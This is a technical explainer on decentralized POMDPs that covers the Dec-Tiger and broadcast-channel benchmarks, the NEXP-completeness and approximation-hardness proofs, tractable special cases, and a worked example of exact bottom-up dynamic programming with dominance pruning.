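# Exact dynamic programming and top-down heuristic search for decentralized POMDPs: computational limits and optimality guarantees

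## What is a Dec-POMDP, and what counts as solving one?

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a mathematical model of a team whose members act over several time steps, share one reward, and each see only part of what is going on. Researchers in artificial intelligence and control theory use it for problems such as robots clearing rubbish from an office building, or battery-powered sensors tracking an intruder. Team members usually cannot tell one another everything they see, because bandwidth or energy is limited. Solving a Dec-POMDP means working out, normally before the team starts, how each member should respond to whatever it may observe, to maximize the team's expected total reward.

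### From one agent to a team

The model builds on two older ones for a single agent. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the exact state at every step. It picks an action and receives a reward, and the state then changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy therefore only has to map each state and time step to an action.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly. After each action it receives an observation, such as a noisy sensor reading, whose probability depends on the hidden state. The agent has to choose its next action based on its past actions and observations.

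A Dec-POMDP puts several agents in that position at once. Their actions together determine how the state changes and what reward the team gets, but no agent sees the others' actions or observations. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues defined the model, which includes the MDP and the POMDP as special cases, and proved that no efficient general algorithm exists even for two agents.

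The definition in Oliehoek and Amato's *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (2016) has nine parts, which one can write as ⟨D, S, A, T, Ω, O, R, h, b₀⟩:

- D is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is a finite set of states.
- A is the set of joint actions. A joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ contains one action for each agent.
- T is the transition function: T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
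- Ω is the set of joint observations o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩, of which agent i sees only oᵢ.
- O is the observation function: O(o | a, s′) is the probability of joint observation o after joint action a has led to s′.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is a single number for the whole team.
- h is the horizon, the number of time steps.
- b₀ is the probability distribution over starting states.

A joint policy π gives every agent a policy of its own. Its value is the expected sum of the shared rewards from the known start distribution:

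V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) | b₀, π ]

The planning problem is to find a joint policy that maximises V.

The agents in a Dec-POMDP do not observe rewards while acting, because a reward could reveal something about the state, and all such information must come through observations. The model also has no separate channel for messages. Agents can still communicate if, for example, one can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark, but marking the board is an ordinary action and seeing the mark is an ordinary observation.

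### Dec-Tiger

The standard small example comes from *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003), which adapted a well-known single-agent puzzle. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other. The two possible arrangements are the problem's states, and they are equally likely. At each step, each agent has three actions: listen, open the left door or open the right door. Each agent then gets one of two observations: the tiger sounds as if it is on the left, or on the right.

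When both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent independently hears the correct side with probability 0.85. When either agent opens a door, the problem resets, with the tiger again equally likely to be behind each door, and both agents receive a meaningless random observation. An agent that was listening cannot tell that the problem has reset.

| Joint action (in either order) | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
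|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| One listens, one opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, one opens right | +9 | −101 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, one opens right | −100 | −100 |

Each agent incurs a penalty of 1 for listening. Opening the same door together doubles the reward if the door is correct and halves the penalty if it is wrong, so the agents have an incentive to act in unison even though they hear different things. Nair and colleagues define a second reward table, identical except that there is no penalty when both agents open the right-hand door and the tiger is behind it, so results for the two versions are not interchangeable.

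### Policy trees, and who does the planning

An agent's policy for a finite horizon can be drawn as a tree. Each node holds an action, and each node except the leaves has one branch for each possible observation. The agent takes the action at the root, follows the branch that matches what it observes, and repeats until it reaches a leaf. Each node therefore corresponds to one observation history, the sequence of observations the agent has received so far. The tree doesn't need to branch on the agent's own past actions, because an agent following a fixed tree can reconstruct them from its observations. Every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so the team loses nothing by ruling out random choices.

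For Dec-Tiger with a horizon of three, Oliehoek and Amato show an optimal joint policy in which both agents use the same tree. Each agent listens twice. If it heard the tiger on the same side both times, it opens the other door, and if the two observations conflict, it listens again. The first two steps give a total reward of −4. Given the tiger's position, each agent hears the correct side twice with probability 0.7225, the wrong side twice with probability 0.0225, and each side once with probability 0.255. The outcomes at the third step are as follows.

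| Third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.522 | +20 | +10.44 |
| One opens the treasure door, one listens | 0.368 | +9 | +3.32 |
| Both listen | 0.065 | −2 | −0.13 |
| They open different doors | 0.033 | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the tiger's door, one listens | 0.011 | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.03 |

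The contributions add up to 9.19, so the joint policy is worth about 5.19. The fourth row shows the loss caused by decentralization. When one agent has heard "left" twice and the other "right" twice, the evidence cancels out. If the agents could share their observations, they would see this and listen again. Because they can't, each is confident and opens a door.

The same calculation works for any fixed joint policy. It starts from the rewards at the last step and works backwards over every combination of state and joint observation history, weighting later rewards by their probability. Choosing among joint policies is the hard part, because their number grows very rapidly with the horizon.

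A single central program with access to the whole model can make that choice offline, computing all the trees and giving one to each agent. The program does not need the agents' observations in advance, because the trees contain a response to every possible history. At run time, as Nair and colleagues put it, the agents do not know each other's observations and actions but do know each other's policies. Execution needs no messages or central controller.

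### Why a team has no shared belief to plan on

A single agent in a POMDP can avoid carrying its whole history around. It can maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and update it by Bayes' rule after taking action a and observing o:

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

In the tiger problem with the same 15% error rate, a single agent's belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 0.5, rises to 0.85 after it hears "left" once, and reaches about 0.97 after it hears "left" again. If the second observation is "right" instead, the belief falls back to 0.5. Planning algorithms for POMDPs rely on the fact that histories leading to the same belief, with the same number of steps remaining, have the same optimal decision, so the agent doesn't need to remember which history occurred.

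This shortcut fails with two agents because the update formula needs the joint action and the joint observation, and each agent knows only its own part of them. Even when an agent can work out the correct odds for the state, it can't choose its best action from those odds alone. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left and one step remains. If its partner is going to open the right door, opening the right door too is worth about +17.9. If its partner is going to open the left door, opening the right door is worth −100, listening about −98, and opening the left door too about −48. The agent's best action is now to open the left door, although its belief about the tiger hasn't changed. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2005), in *MAA*, use the language of game theory to make the general point that one strategy for an agent is better or worse than another only relative to what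 the remaining agents do.

In practice the partner's action will depend on what the partner has heard, which is correlated with where the tiger is. An agent would therefore need a joint distribution over states and its partner's histories, which is how Nair and colleagues define a multiagent belief. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2004), instead use a distribution over states and the policy trees the other agents may follow from then on. Both definitions work, but they require assumptions about the other agents' policies, which the planner is still trying to find. Oliehoek and Amato therefore treat such beliefs as tools for "what-if" reasoning during planning.

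If the agents could broadcast every observation instantly and without penalty, they would all hold the same joint belief, and the team would amount to a single POMDP agent choosing joint actions. In *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2005) knew of no compact representation of beliefs for a team that lacks such communication. By 2016, Oliehoek and Amato could cite a method that merges some of an individual agent's histories without loss, but none that replaces them all as a belief state does in a single-agent POMDP.

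### The broadcast channel

In the second running example, two nodes in a network share a channel that can carry one message per time step. Each node has a buffer with room for one message, and at each step it either sends or waits. The team earns a reward of 1 whenever a message gets through. If both nodes send at once, the messages collide and stay in their buffers. After each step, each node receives a noisy signal of whether a collision occurred. In the version that Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues tested, the first node's buffer refills with probability 0.9 after it sends and the second's with probability 0.1.

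They report that the best joint policy for four steps, starting with both buffers full, earns 3.89 out of a possible 4. A fixed timetable that ignores observations achieves this. The first node sends at step one and the second at step two, both with certain success. By step three the first node's buffer has had two chances to refill, so it holds a message with probability 0.99. After sending at step three, the node has a message to send at step four with probability 0.9. In Dec-Tiger, by contrast, a team that ignores its observations can do no better than listen forever at −2 per step. The channel is therefore a fairly easy test of coordination over short horizons, which fits with a remark by Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, that their methods uncovered properties of this benchmark that make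 it much easier to solve.

Descriptions of the broadcast channel problem differ. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues count five states, with two actions and two observations per agent. Oliehoek and Amato count four states, because each of the two buffers is either empty or full. They describe five observations in their text, combining the buffer's contents with information about collisions, but list two in their table of benchmark sizes. The version in the software library POSGGym, documented as *Multi Access Broadcast Channel*, also has two-valued buffers and two observations, and its collision signal is correct 90% of the time. Published values for this problem are comparable only if they come from the same version.

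Both problems are small but still in use. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) tests its method on both, and *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) includes an adapted Dec-Tiger among its benchmarks.

### Three standards for a solution

A joint policy is team-optimal if no other joint policy has a higher value. This is the strict meaning of solving a Dec-POMDP.

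A joint policy is person-by-person optimal if no single agent can raise its value by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This makes it a Nash equilibrium of a game in which all agents have the same payoff. Every team-optimal joint policy is person-by-person optimal, but so are some poor ones. In Dec-Tiger with a single step and no information, the expected reward is −15 if both agents open the left door. If one agent switches to listening, the reward falls to −46, and if it switches to the right door, the reward falls to −100. Opening the left door together is therefore person-by-person optimal, even though the team would get −2 if both agents listened.

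A joint policy π is ε-optimal if V(π) ≥ V(π*) − ε, where π* is team-optimal and ε is a margin chosen in advance. In the one-step example, the value of opening the left door together is 13 below the optimum, so that policy is ε-optimal only if ε is at least 13. An algorithm with an ε-guarantee must return an ε-optimal policy for every problem it accepts, which is a much stronger property than coming close to the optimum on a few benchmarks.

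Researchers disagree about how much the strict standard matters in practice. Seuken and Zilberstein judged in 2005 that optimal algorithms had mostly theoretical significance because the problem is so hard. Oliehoek and colleagues answer that worst-case results are a poor guide to many actual problems, and that optimal values are needed to evaluate approximate methods. If two approximate planners both miss a good joint policy, comparing them will not reveal it. Optimal values are useful for this purpose even to someone who never intends to deploy an exact planner, but they are available only for problems small enough for an exact planner to solve.

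Exact planners come in two main families. Bottom-up methods, also known as dynamic programming, start with plans for the last time step and repeatedly combine them into plans that start one step earlier, an operation called the backup. Top-down methods start with the team's first actions and extend partial joint policies forward in time.

Top-down planning is often called "heuristic search", a phrase with two meanings. Oliehoek and colleagues use it for an exact method, in which an optimistic estimate of future reward guides the search and the result is still team-optimal. Elsewhere, "heuristic" describes a method that tends to find good plans but offers no guarantees. Oliehoek and Amato include several top-down searches of this second kind in their chapter on approximate and heuristic planning.

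## How hard is the problem for any algorithm?

The most direct way to solve a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is to list every deterministic joint policy, compute the value of each and keep the best. This always returns an optimal joint policy, but the list becomes unmanageable when the horizon is longer than a few time steps.

### Counting the policies

Write |A| and |O| for the number of actions and observations available to one agent. The agent's policy tree has one node at the first step, |O| nodes at the second, |O|² at the third, and so on. With horizon h, the total is

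1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(h−1) = (|O|^h − 1) / (|O| − 1)

Any of the |A| actions can go at each node, whatever the other nodes contain. The number of policies for one agent is therefore

|A|^((|O|^h − 1) / (|O| − 1))

In Dec-Tiger each agent has three actions and two observations, which gives these counts:

| Horizon | Nodes in one tree | Policies per agent | Joint policies (two agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
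| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6.18 × 10¹⁴ | about 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need about 57 hours for horizon four and about 12 trillion years for horizon five.

Some inputs increase the number of policies much more than others. Dec-Tiger at horizon four has 14 million policies per agent. A fourth action would raise that number to about a billion. A third observation would raise it to about 10¹⁹, because each policy tree would have 40 nodes instead of 15. A third agent would not change the number per agent, but the number of joint policies would be the cube of that number instead of the square, or about 3 × 10²¹. In general, the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of agents and doubly exponentially with the horizon,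 meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a Dec-Tiger with a thousand hidden states but the same actions and observations would have the same number of policies. As Oliehoek and colleagues point out, states affect this brute-force method only when it evaluates a policy, and the computation this takes grows linearly with the number of states.

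Having many candidate policies does not prove that a problem is hard. A single POMDP agent with three actions and two observations also has 14,348,907 policy trees at horizon four, yet POMDP planners do not need to examine them all. An algorithm for teams might also avoid examining every candidate, and ruling that out for the worst case requires an argument about all possible algorithms.

### P, PSPACE and NEXP

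Bernstein and colleagues first turn planning into a yes-or-no question: does a given Dec-POMDP have a joint policy whose value is at least a given threshold K? They then place this question in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory they require as the input grows. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently converted into it, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class.

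| Class | Resources that suffice | Complete planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | Time polynomial in the input size | MDP |
| NP | Polynomial time, given a lucky guess | |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no separate limit on time | POMDP |
| EXP | Exponential time | |
| NEXP | Exponential time, given a lucky guess | Dec-POMDP with two or more agents |

The planning results in the table are for finite horizons shorter than the number of states. Each class contains all those above it. A "lucky guess" is one made by an imaginary nondeterministic computer, which finds the right choice whenever one exists and then only has to check it. A real computer may have to try every guess. In NEXP the guess can be exponentially long, so the number of possible guesses can be doubly exponential.

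No polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP, because P and NEXP are provably different. The corresponding claim for POMDPs requires assuming that P and PSPACE are different. Solving Dec-POMDPs takes more than exponential time if EXP and NEXP are different, which Bernstein and colleagues describe as widely believed but unproved.

Intuitively, the complexity jumps from PSPACE to NEXP because a planner for two agents cannot evaluate each branch of the history tree separately. A planner for one agent can. At each history it tries every action, averages over the observations that might follow, and keeps only the best value. This can take exponential time, but the planner stores only the branch it is on. With two agents, each agent must take the same action in all situations that look the same to it, and those situations can lie on different branches, depending on what its partner has seen.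 If the planner erases a branch, it loses the action choices that it must repeat on other branches.

Any Dec-POMDP can be rewritten exactly as a single-agent MDP, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, but this does not remove the difficulty. MDPs are easy to solve only relative to the number of their states, and the states of the rewritten problem are occupancy states, which are probability distributions over hidden states and all the agents' histories. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* that this space grows exponentially with time and the number of agents.

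### Guess and check

Showing that the problem belongs to NEXP is the easier half of the proof. A joint policy gives each agent a table that lists an action for every observation history. If the horizon is shorter than the number of states, these tables are at most exponentially large, so the imaginary computer can guess them and write them down in exponential time. It can also evaluate the joint policy and compare its value with K in exponential time.

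The condition on the horizon is needed because an input can express a huge horizon in a few digits. A horizon of one billion takes ten digits to write, but its policy table would have about 2 to the power of one billion entries even with only two observations. Without the condition, the problem is still at least as hard as any problem in NEXP, but the guess-and-check argument no longer shows that it is in NEXP.

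### The tiling proof

For the other half, Bernstein and colleagues rewrite the tiling problem, already known to be NEXP-complete, as a Dec-POMDP. The input to the tiling problem is a set of square tile types, a list of which types may sit side by side, a list of which may sit one above the other, and a board size n. The problem is to decide whether the n × n board can be filled while obeying both lists, with tile type 0 in the top-left corner. Because the input gives n in binary, eleven digits are enough to specify a 1,024 × 1,024 board with more than a million squares.

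The original conference version of the proof, which Bernstein and colleagues published in 2000, is the simpler one. It uses a two-agent Dec-POMDP that runs as follows:

1. Coin flips determine the coordinates of two squares, one bit per step. For the 1,024 × 1,024 board this takes 40 steps, during which the agents can do nothing but watch.
2. Agent 1 sees only the bits of the first square, and agent 2 sees only the bits of the second.
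3. Each agent then names a tile type for its own square.
4. The team receives 0 if the two answers pass all the checks below, and −1 otherwise.

The checks are:

- If the squares are the same, the tile types must match.
- If the first square is the top-left corner, its tile must be type 0.
- If the second square is immediately to the right of the first, the pair must be on the side-by-side list.
- If the second square is immediately below the first, the pair must be on the vertical list.

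The model must be small for the conversion to be efficient, so it can't have a separate state for each pair of squares, of which the example board has about a trillion. Its state records only how the two squares relate. To tell whether they are the same, the model only has to track whether every pair of bits so far has matched. Neighbours are almost as easy to detect. Adding one to a binary number turns the ones at its end into zeros, turns the next zero into a one and leaves the rest unchanged. A few states are enough to recognise this pattern when the bits arrive lowest first.

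An agent's policy assigns a tile type to every sequence of bits it might see, and therefore to every square, so each policy is a complete tiling of the board. If a valid tiling exists, both agents can follow it and the team always receives 0. If the expected reward is 0, the agents pass every check, whichever squares come up. Passing the first check guarantees that both agents use the same tiling, and passing the others guarantees that it is valid. So with K set to 0, the answer to the planning question is yes exactly when a valid tiling exists.

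The proof depends on neither agent knowing which square the other has. Suppose there are two tile types, 0 and 1, and the only permitted side-by-side pair is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Each type may sit above itself. No valid tiling of a 4 × 4 board exists, because the second column would have to be all 1s and no tile can go to the right of a 1. Yet a single agent that saw both squares could always pass by answering 0 and 1 when the second square was to the right of the first, and 0 and 0 otherwise. Two agents that each see only their own square can't adjust their answers in this way, so they need one tiling that works everywhere.

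In this version, the relation between the squares is hidden from both agents. That left open whether two-agent problems are easier when the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state, a special case called a Dec-MDP. The 2002 proof showed that two-agent Dec-MDPs are also NEXP-complete. After naming their tiles, the agents must repeat the coordinates they saw, bit by bit, and the model computes from these repetitions how the squares are related. To keep each agent honest, the model stores one bit of that agent's square and shows it only to the partner. An agent that misreports risks a penalty because it can't tell which bit is being checked. Splitting information between the agents therefore makes the problem hard even when together they have all of it.

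### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

Settling for a near-optimal joint policy does not make the problem easier in the worst case. In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein model agents as provers in multi-prover interactive protocols, where a verifier questions several parties that can't confer. They show that some complexity bounds for coordination still hold when approximate solutions are allowed. As Oliehoek and colleagues state the result for Dec-POMDPs, finding an ε-optimal joint policy is also NEXP-complete.

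The tiling construction shows why. Each pair of squares comes up with probability 1/n⁴. If no valid tiling exists, every joint policy fails on at least one pair, so its expected reward is at most −1/n⁴. Raising the penalty for failure from 1 to 3εn⁴ lengthens the input only modestly. The best joint policy is still worth 0 if a valid tiling exists, but at most −3ε if none does. An ε-optimal joint policy would therefore be worth at least −ε if a valid tiling exists and at most −3ε otherwise, so computing its value would determine whether one exists.

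That computation takes exponential time. If a planner could also find an ε-optimal joint policy in exponential time for every instance, the two steps together would solve tiling in exponential time, and EXP would equal NEXP. So unless the two classes are equal, no single-exponential method can guarantee an error within a chosen ε on every Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and colleagues conclude that the effective approximate methods of their time had no quality guarantees.

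Weaker guarantees are still possible. Rewards in Dec-Tiger lie between −101 and 20 per step, so any joint policy is within 121h of the optimum, but this bound is too loose to be useful. A planner can also compute an upper bound on the optimal value of a particular problem and compare its policy's value with that bound, but the bounds that are easier to compute tend to be too loose, according to Oliehoek and colleagues. Other guarantees don't limit the distance from the team optimum. For example, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, prove that their method converges in polynomial time to a joint policy that is person-by-person optimal among those with a fixed amount of memory.

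### Infinite horizons

When the team acts forever, the planning question becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every instance. Bernstein and colleagues derive this from an earlier result that the same question is undecidable for single-agent POMDPs. Adding a second agent whose actions have no effect turns any POMDP into a two-agent problem, so a general algorithm for teams would also solve the single-agent problem.

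Approximation does help here. Infinite-horizon models often use a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. If no reward exceeds c in size, everything from step ℓ onwards adds up to at most cγ^ℓ/(1 − γ). Peralez and colleagues choose ℓ so that this remainder is no larger than ε, then plan for ℓ steps only. With Dec-Tiger's rewards, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the cut comes after 66 steps. (Because the neglected rewards could favour the optimal policy and count against the chosen one, the total loss could reach 2ε, so a strict guarantee requires halving ε first.)

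Cutting the horizon makes the problem solvable in principle, but a 66-step policy tree with two observations has about 7 × 10¹⁹ nodes. Policy iteration methods avoid such trees by using finite-state controllers, small machines that choose actions and update an internal memory. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) presents a policy iteration algorithm that comes within ε of the optimum using finite time and memory.

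### Easier special cases

The hardness results apply to Dec-POMDPs in general, but particular kinds of team can be much easier to plan for. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, use the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own position but can't see the other, and neither affects the other's movements or observations. The problem is a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, in which the robots interact only through the shared reward for meeting.

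In such a problem, a robot's past positions are no use to it, because it already knows where it is and its history carries no information about its partner. An optimal policy therefore needs only the current position and the time. On a 10 × 10 grid with a horizon of 10, such a policy is a table of 1,000 entries, whereas one based on full histories could need about 10¹⁸. The imaginary computer can guess and check the smaller table in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

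The problem becomes easier still if the robots have a single possible meeting place and every move carries the same penalty. Each robot then takes its own fastest route, and the problem is P-complete. With several meeting places, it remains P-complete only if no robot ever gains by switching meeting places partway.

In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein examined models in which agents are only partly independent. In one, agents have separate states and rewards, but an event caused by one agent can change the outcome of another's action. In another, agents interact only by changing which actions are available to others, like two people who otherwise ignore each other but share one rowboat for crossing a stream. Both models are as hard as the general problem.

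| Type of finite-horizon Dec-MDP | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| No further restriction | NEXP-complete |
| Independent rewards only | NEXP-complete |
| Separate agents, except that one's choices limit the other's actions | NEXP-complete |
| Separate agents, except for events that affect the other agent | NEXP-complete |
| The same, with dependencies at most logarithmic in the number of states | In NP |
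| Independent transitions and observations, shared reward | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |

Shared rewards are thus less of an obstacle than shared dynamics. If one agent's behaviour can affect what another sees or can do, an agent's history may contain information about its partner, and its policy may have to use that information.

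Goldman and Zilberstein left open how hard the problem is when transitions and observations are independent but the agents can't fully observe even their own local states. This case is PSPACE-hard, because adding an idle second agent to an ordinary POMDP makes it an instance of this problem.

Communication reliably helps only if the penalty for sending messages is low enough. If agents share all their information without penalty, a Dec-MDP with independent observations becomes P-complete. When messages carry a penalty, Goldman and Zilberstein find no change in the worst-case complexity of any class they study. This is unsurprising for the general problem, because the penalty can be so high that the best team never sends a message.

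More recent work looks for tractable cases between these extremes. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) studies teams that share some of their information as they act. If the agents' joint observations are informative enough about the state, a planner can discard older shared information and still obtain a good approximation. The method also requires certain structural conditions, including that the team's decision problem at each control step is tractable by itself.

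### Typical instances

A worst-case result guarantees only that some instances are hard. The tiling instances are unusual because every observation history stands for a different square and may need a different tile, so a planner can't safely treat any two histories as equivalent. In Dec-Tiger, by contrast, while both agents keep listening, all that matters is how many times an agent has heard "left" and "right", not the order. After ten observations there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 distinct totals.

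Planners can exploit regularities like this. Oliehoek and colleagues report that on many problems their exact method scales far better than a doubly exponential dependence on the horizon would suggest. Sinha and colleagues find that their polynomial-time method gets close to the best known values on several standard benchmarks, despite its limited memory and merely local guarantee. Both findings show that not every instance is as hard as the worst case. But they come from hand-designed test problems, and nobody knows how well those represent the problems that real teams face. Allen and Zilberstein call average-case difficulty a vital open problem, and note that it is often unclear what an "average" planning problem would be.

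## How does exact bottom-up dynamic programming work?

In 2004, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues published the first exact algorithm to improve on listing every joint policy. They designed it for partially observable stochastic games, in which each agent may have its own reward function. A Dec-POMDP is the special case where all agents share one reward function. After each backup, the algorithm removes policy trees that the team doesn't need for an optimal joint policy.

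The 2004 bottom-up algorithm combines two older techniques. Dynamic programming for POMDPs discards a plan if, whatever the agent believes about the hidden state, some other plan is at least as good. Game theorists apply a similar rule to a player's beliefs about the other players' strategies. A team member is uncertain about both the state and its partners' plans, so the algorithm compares its plans, represented as trees, under joint beliefs about both.

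For a problem with horizon h, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each agent one one-step tree for each of its actions. These are its candidate plans for the last time step.
2. For each agent, build every tree that is one step longer and whose subtrees all come from the agent's current set. This is the exhaustive backup.
3. Compute what each new tree is worth in every situation it might start from.
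4. Remove dominated trees, going from agent to agent until no agent has any left to remove.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the trees are h steps long.
6. Combine the remaining trees into joint policies, compute the value of each from the start distribution b₀, and return the best.

### Growing the trees

The broadcast channel is small enough to work through by hand. The calculations below use the POSGGym version, with refill probabilities of 0.9 for node 1 and 0.1 for node 2, and collision signals that are correct 90% of the time. They also assume that errors in the two signals are independent, and that a node that tries to send with an empty buffer transmits nothing.

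For the last time step, each node has two one-step trees, "send" and "wait". Both are worth keeping because, when both buffers are full, a node should send if the other waits and wait if the other sends.

The exhaustive backup then puts every possible action at a new root and attaches every possible combination of existing trees below it, one for each observation. If an agent has |Q| trees, |A| actions and |O| observations, the number of new trees is

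|A| · |Q|^|O|

For each node of the channel, this gives 2 · 2² = 8 two-step trees. Four begin by sending and four by waiting. In each group, the trees differ at the second step, where the node always sends, always waits, sends only if the signal was "collision", or sends only if it was "no collision".

### What a tree is worth

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that a tree's expected reward depends on how likely each state is when the tree starts and on how likely the other agents are to select each of their own trees. A two-step tree therefore has no single value, because the planner has not yet chosen the policy for the earlier steps.

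The planner therefore computes a value for every combination. Let q = ⟨q₁, …, qₙ⟩ contain one tree for each agent, let a be the joint action at their roots, and let q↓o be the subtrees that the agents follow after joint observation o. Then

V(s, q) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ Σₒ T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | a, s′) · V(s′, q↓o)

With one step to go, the sum disappears and the value is R(s, a). For longer trees, the planner already computed the values on the right-hand side in the previous round, so it needs only a one-step lookahead.

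Each tree qᵢ of agent i has a value vector that lists V(s, qᵢ, q₋ᵢ) for every state s and every choice q₋ᵢ of trees for the other agents. In the channel problem, with four states and eight trees for the partner, each vector has 32 entries.

A multi-agent belief bᵢ is a probability distribution over these same combinations of hidden state and other agents' remaining trees. The value of a tree at a belief is the average of the entries in its value vector, weighted by the belief:

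V(bᵢ, qᵢ) = Σ bᵢ(s, q₋ᵢ) · V(s, qᵢ, q₋ᵢ)

For the Dec-Tiger agent that was 97% sure of the tiger's position, each door its partner might open gives a different multi-agent belief, even though the state probabilities are the same. The belief has to cover the partner's whole remaining policy tree because any of the partner's remaining actions can affect the shared reward.

The table below shows part of the value vectors for node 1's four trees that begin with waiting. It covers only the state where both buffers are full and node 2's four trees that ignore its signal.

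| Node 2's tree | Wait, then send | Wait, then wait | Wait, then send only after "collision" | Wait, then send only after "no collision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send, then send | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Send, then wait | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Wait, then send | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wait, then wait | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For the first entry, node 2's message goes through at the first step, for a reward of 1. Node 2 then refills with probability 0.1. Both nodes send at the second step, so node 1's message gets through only if node 2 has not refilled. This adds 0.9 to the expected reward.

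### Pruning by hand

In node 1's last two trees in the table, its next action depends on the collision signal. A node that has just waited can't have been in a collision, so its signal is "collision" with probability 0.1 and "no collision" with probability 0.9, whatever the state and whatever node 2 does or hears. Basing the next action on this signal is therefore the same as choosing it at random with those probabilities.

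The tree in the third column sends at the second step with probability 0.1 and waits with probability 0.9, so its value is exactly 0.1 times the first column plus 0.9 times the second. In the top row, for example, 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.18. The fourth column is the same mixture with the weights swapped. These equalities hold for all 32 entries, including those where node 2 reacts to its own signal, so node 1 can discard both reacting trees without losing any value. The same argument applies to node 2.

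No single tree justifies either removal. "Wait, then send" is worth more than the third tree in the top row but less in the third row, and the reverse is true of "wait, then wait". Whatever node 1 believes, at least one of these two trees is as good as the third, because a weighted average of two values can't exceed both of them.

The signal is more useful after a node has sent. Suppose both buffers are full and node 1 thinks node 2 is equally likely to send and then wait, or to wait and then send. The tree in which node 1 sends, then sends again after "collision" but waits after "no collision", is worth 0.9 in the first case and 1.91 in the second, an average of 1.405. Node 1's next best tree, which sends twice regardless of the signal, averages 1.05.

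Yet if node 1 knew which case it was in, it would have a better plan. "Wait, then send" earns 2 in the first case, and "send, then wait" earns 2 in the second. The dominance test must also consider uncertain beliefs, because a test limited to known states and known partner trees would wrongly discard the tree that reacts to the signal.

For both nodes, each of the six remaining trees is strictly best at some belief, so no more can be pruned at this length. Seuken and Zilberstein report the same reduction from eight trees to six.

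### The dominance test

Most problems lack such a shortcut, so the planner uses linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear function under linear constraints. The test has two equivalent forms.

The first form searches for a belief at which the tree q beats every alternative:

- Maximize d over all multi-agent beliefs b.
- For every other tree q′ of the same agent, require Σ b(s, q₋ᵢ) · [V(s, q, q₋ᵢ) − V(s, q′, q₋ᵢ)] ≥ d.
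- Require the probabilities in b to be non-negative and add up to 1.

If the largest possible d is positive, q is strictly best at some belief, and the planner keeps it. Otherwise, at every belief some other tree is at least as good, and the planner removes q.

The second form searches for a mixture of other trees that can stand in for q everywhere:

- Maximize e over all probability distributions p on the agent's other trees.
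- For every state s and every combination q₋ᵢ of the others' trees, require Σ p(q′) · V(s, q′, q₋ᵢ) − V(s, q, q₋ᵢ) ≥ e.
- Require the weights in p to be non-negative and add up to 1.

The planner removes q if the largest possible e is zero or positive. In the channel example, the 10/90 mixture gives e = 0 for node 1's third tree. For each of node 1's eight trees, the first program solves for 32 probabilities and compares the tree with the other seven, while the second solves for seven weights and checks 32 situations.

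The two forms always agree because the optimal e is −d. This follows from linear programming duality, which pairs each maximization problem with a minimization problem that has the same optimal value. The first form shows only that each belief has some good alternative, which may differ from belief to belief. Duality implies that a single mixture works at every belief, and the optimality proof relies on this.

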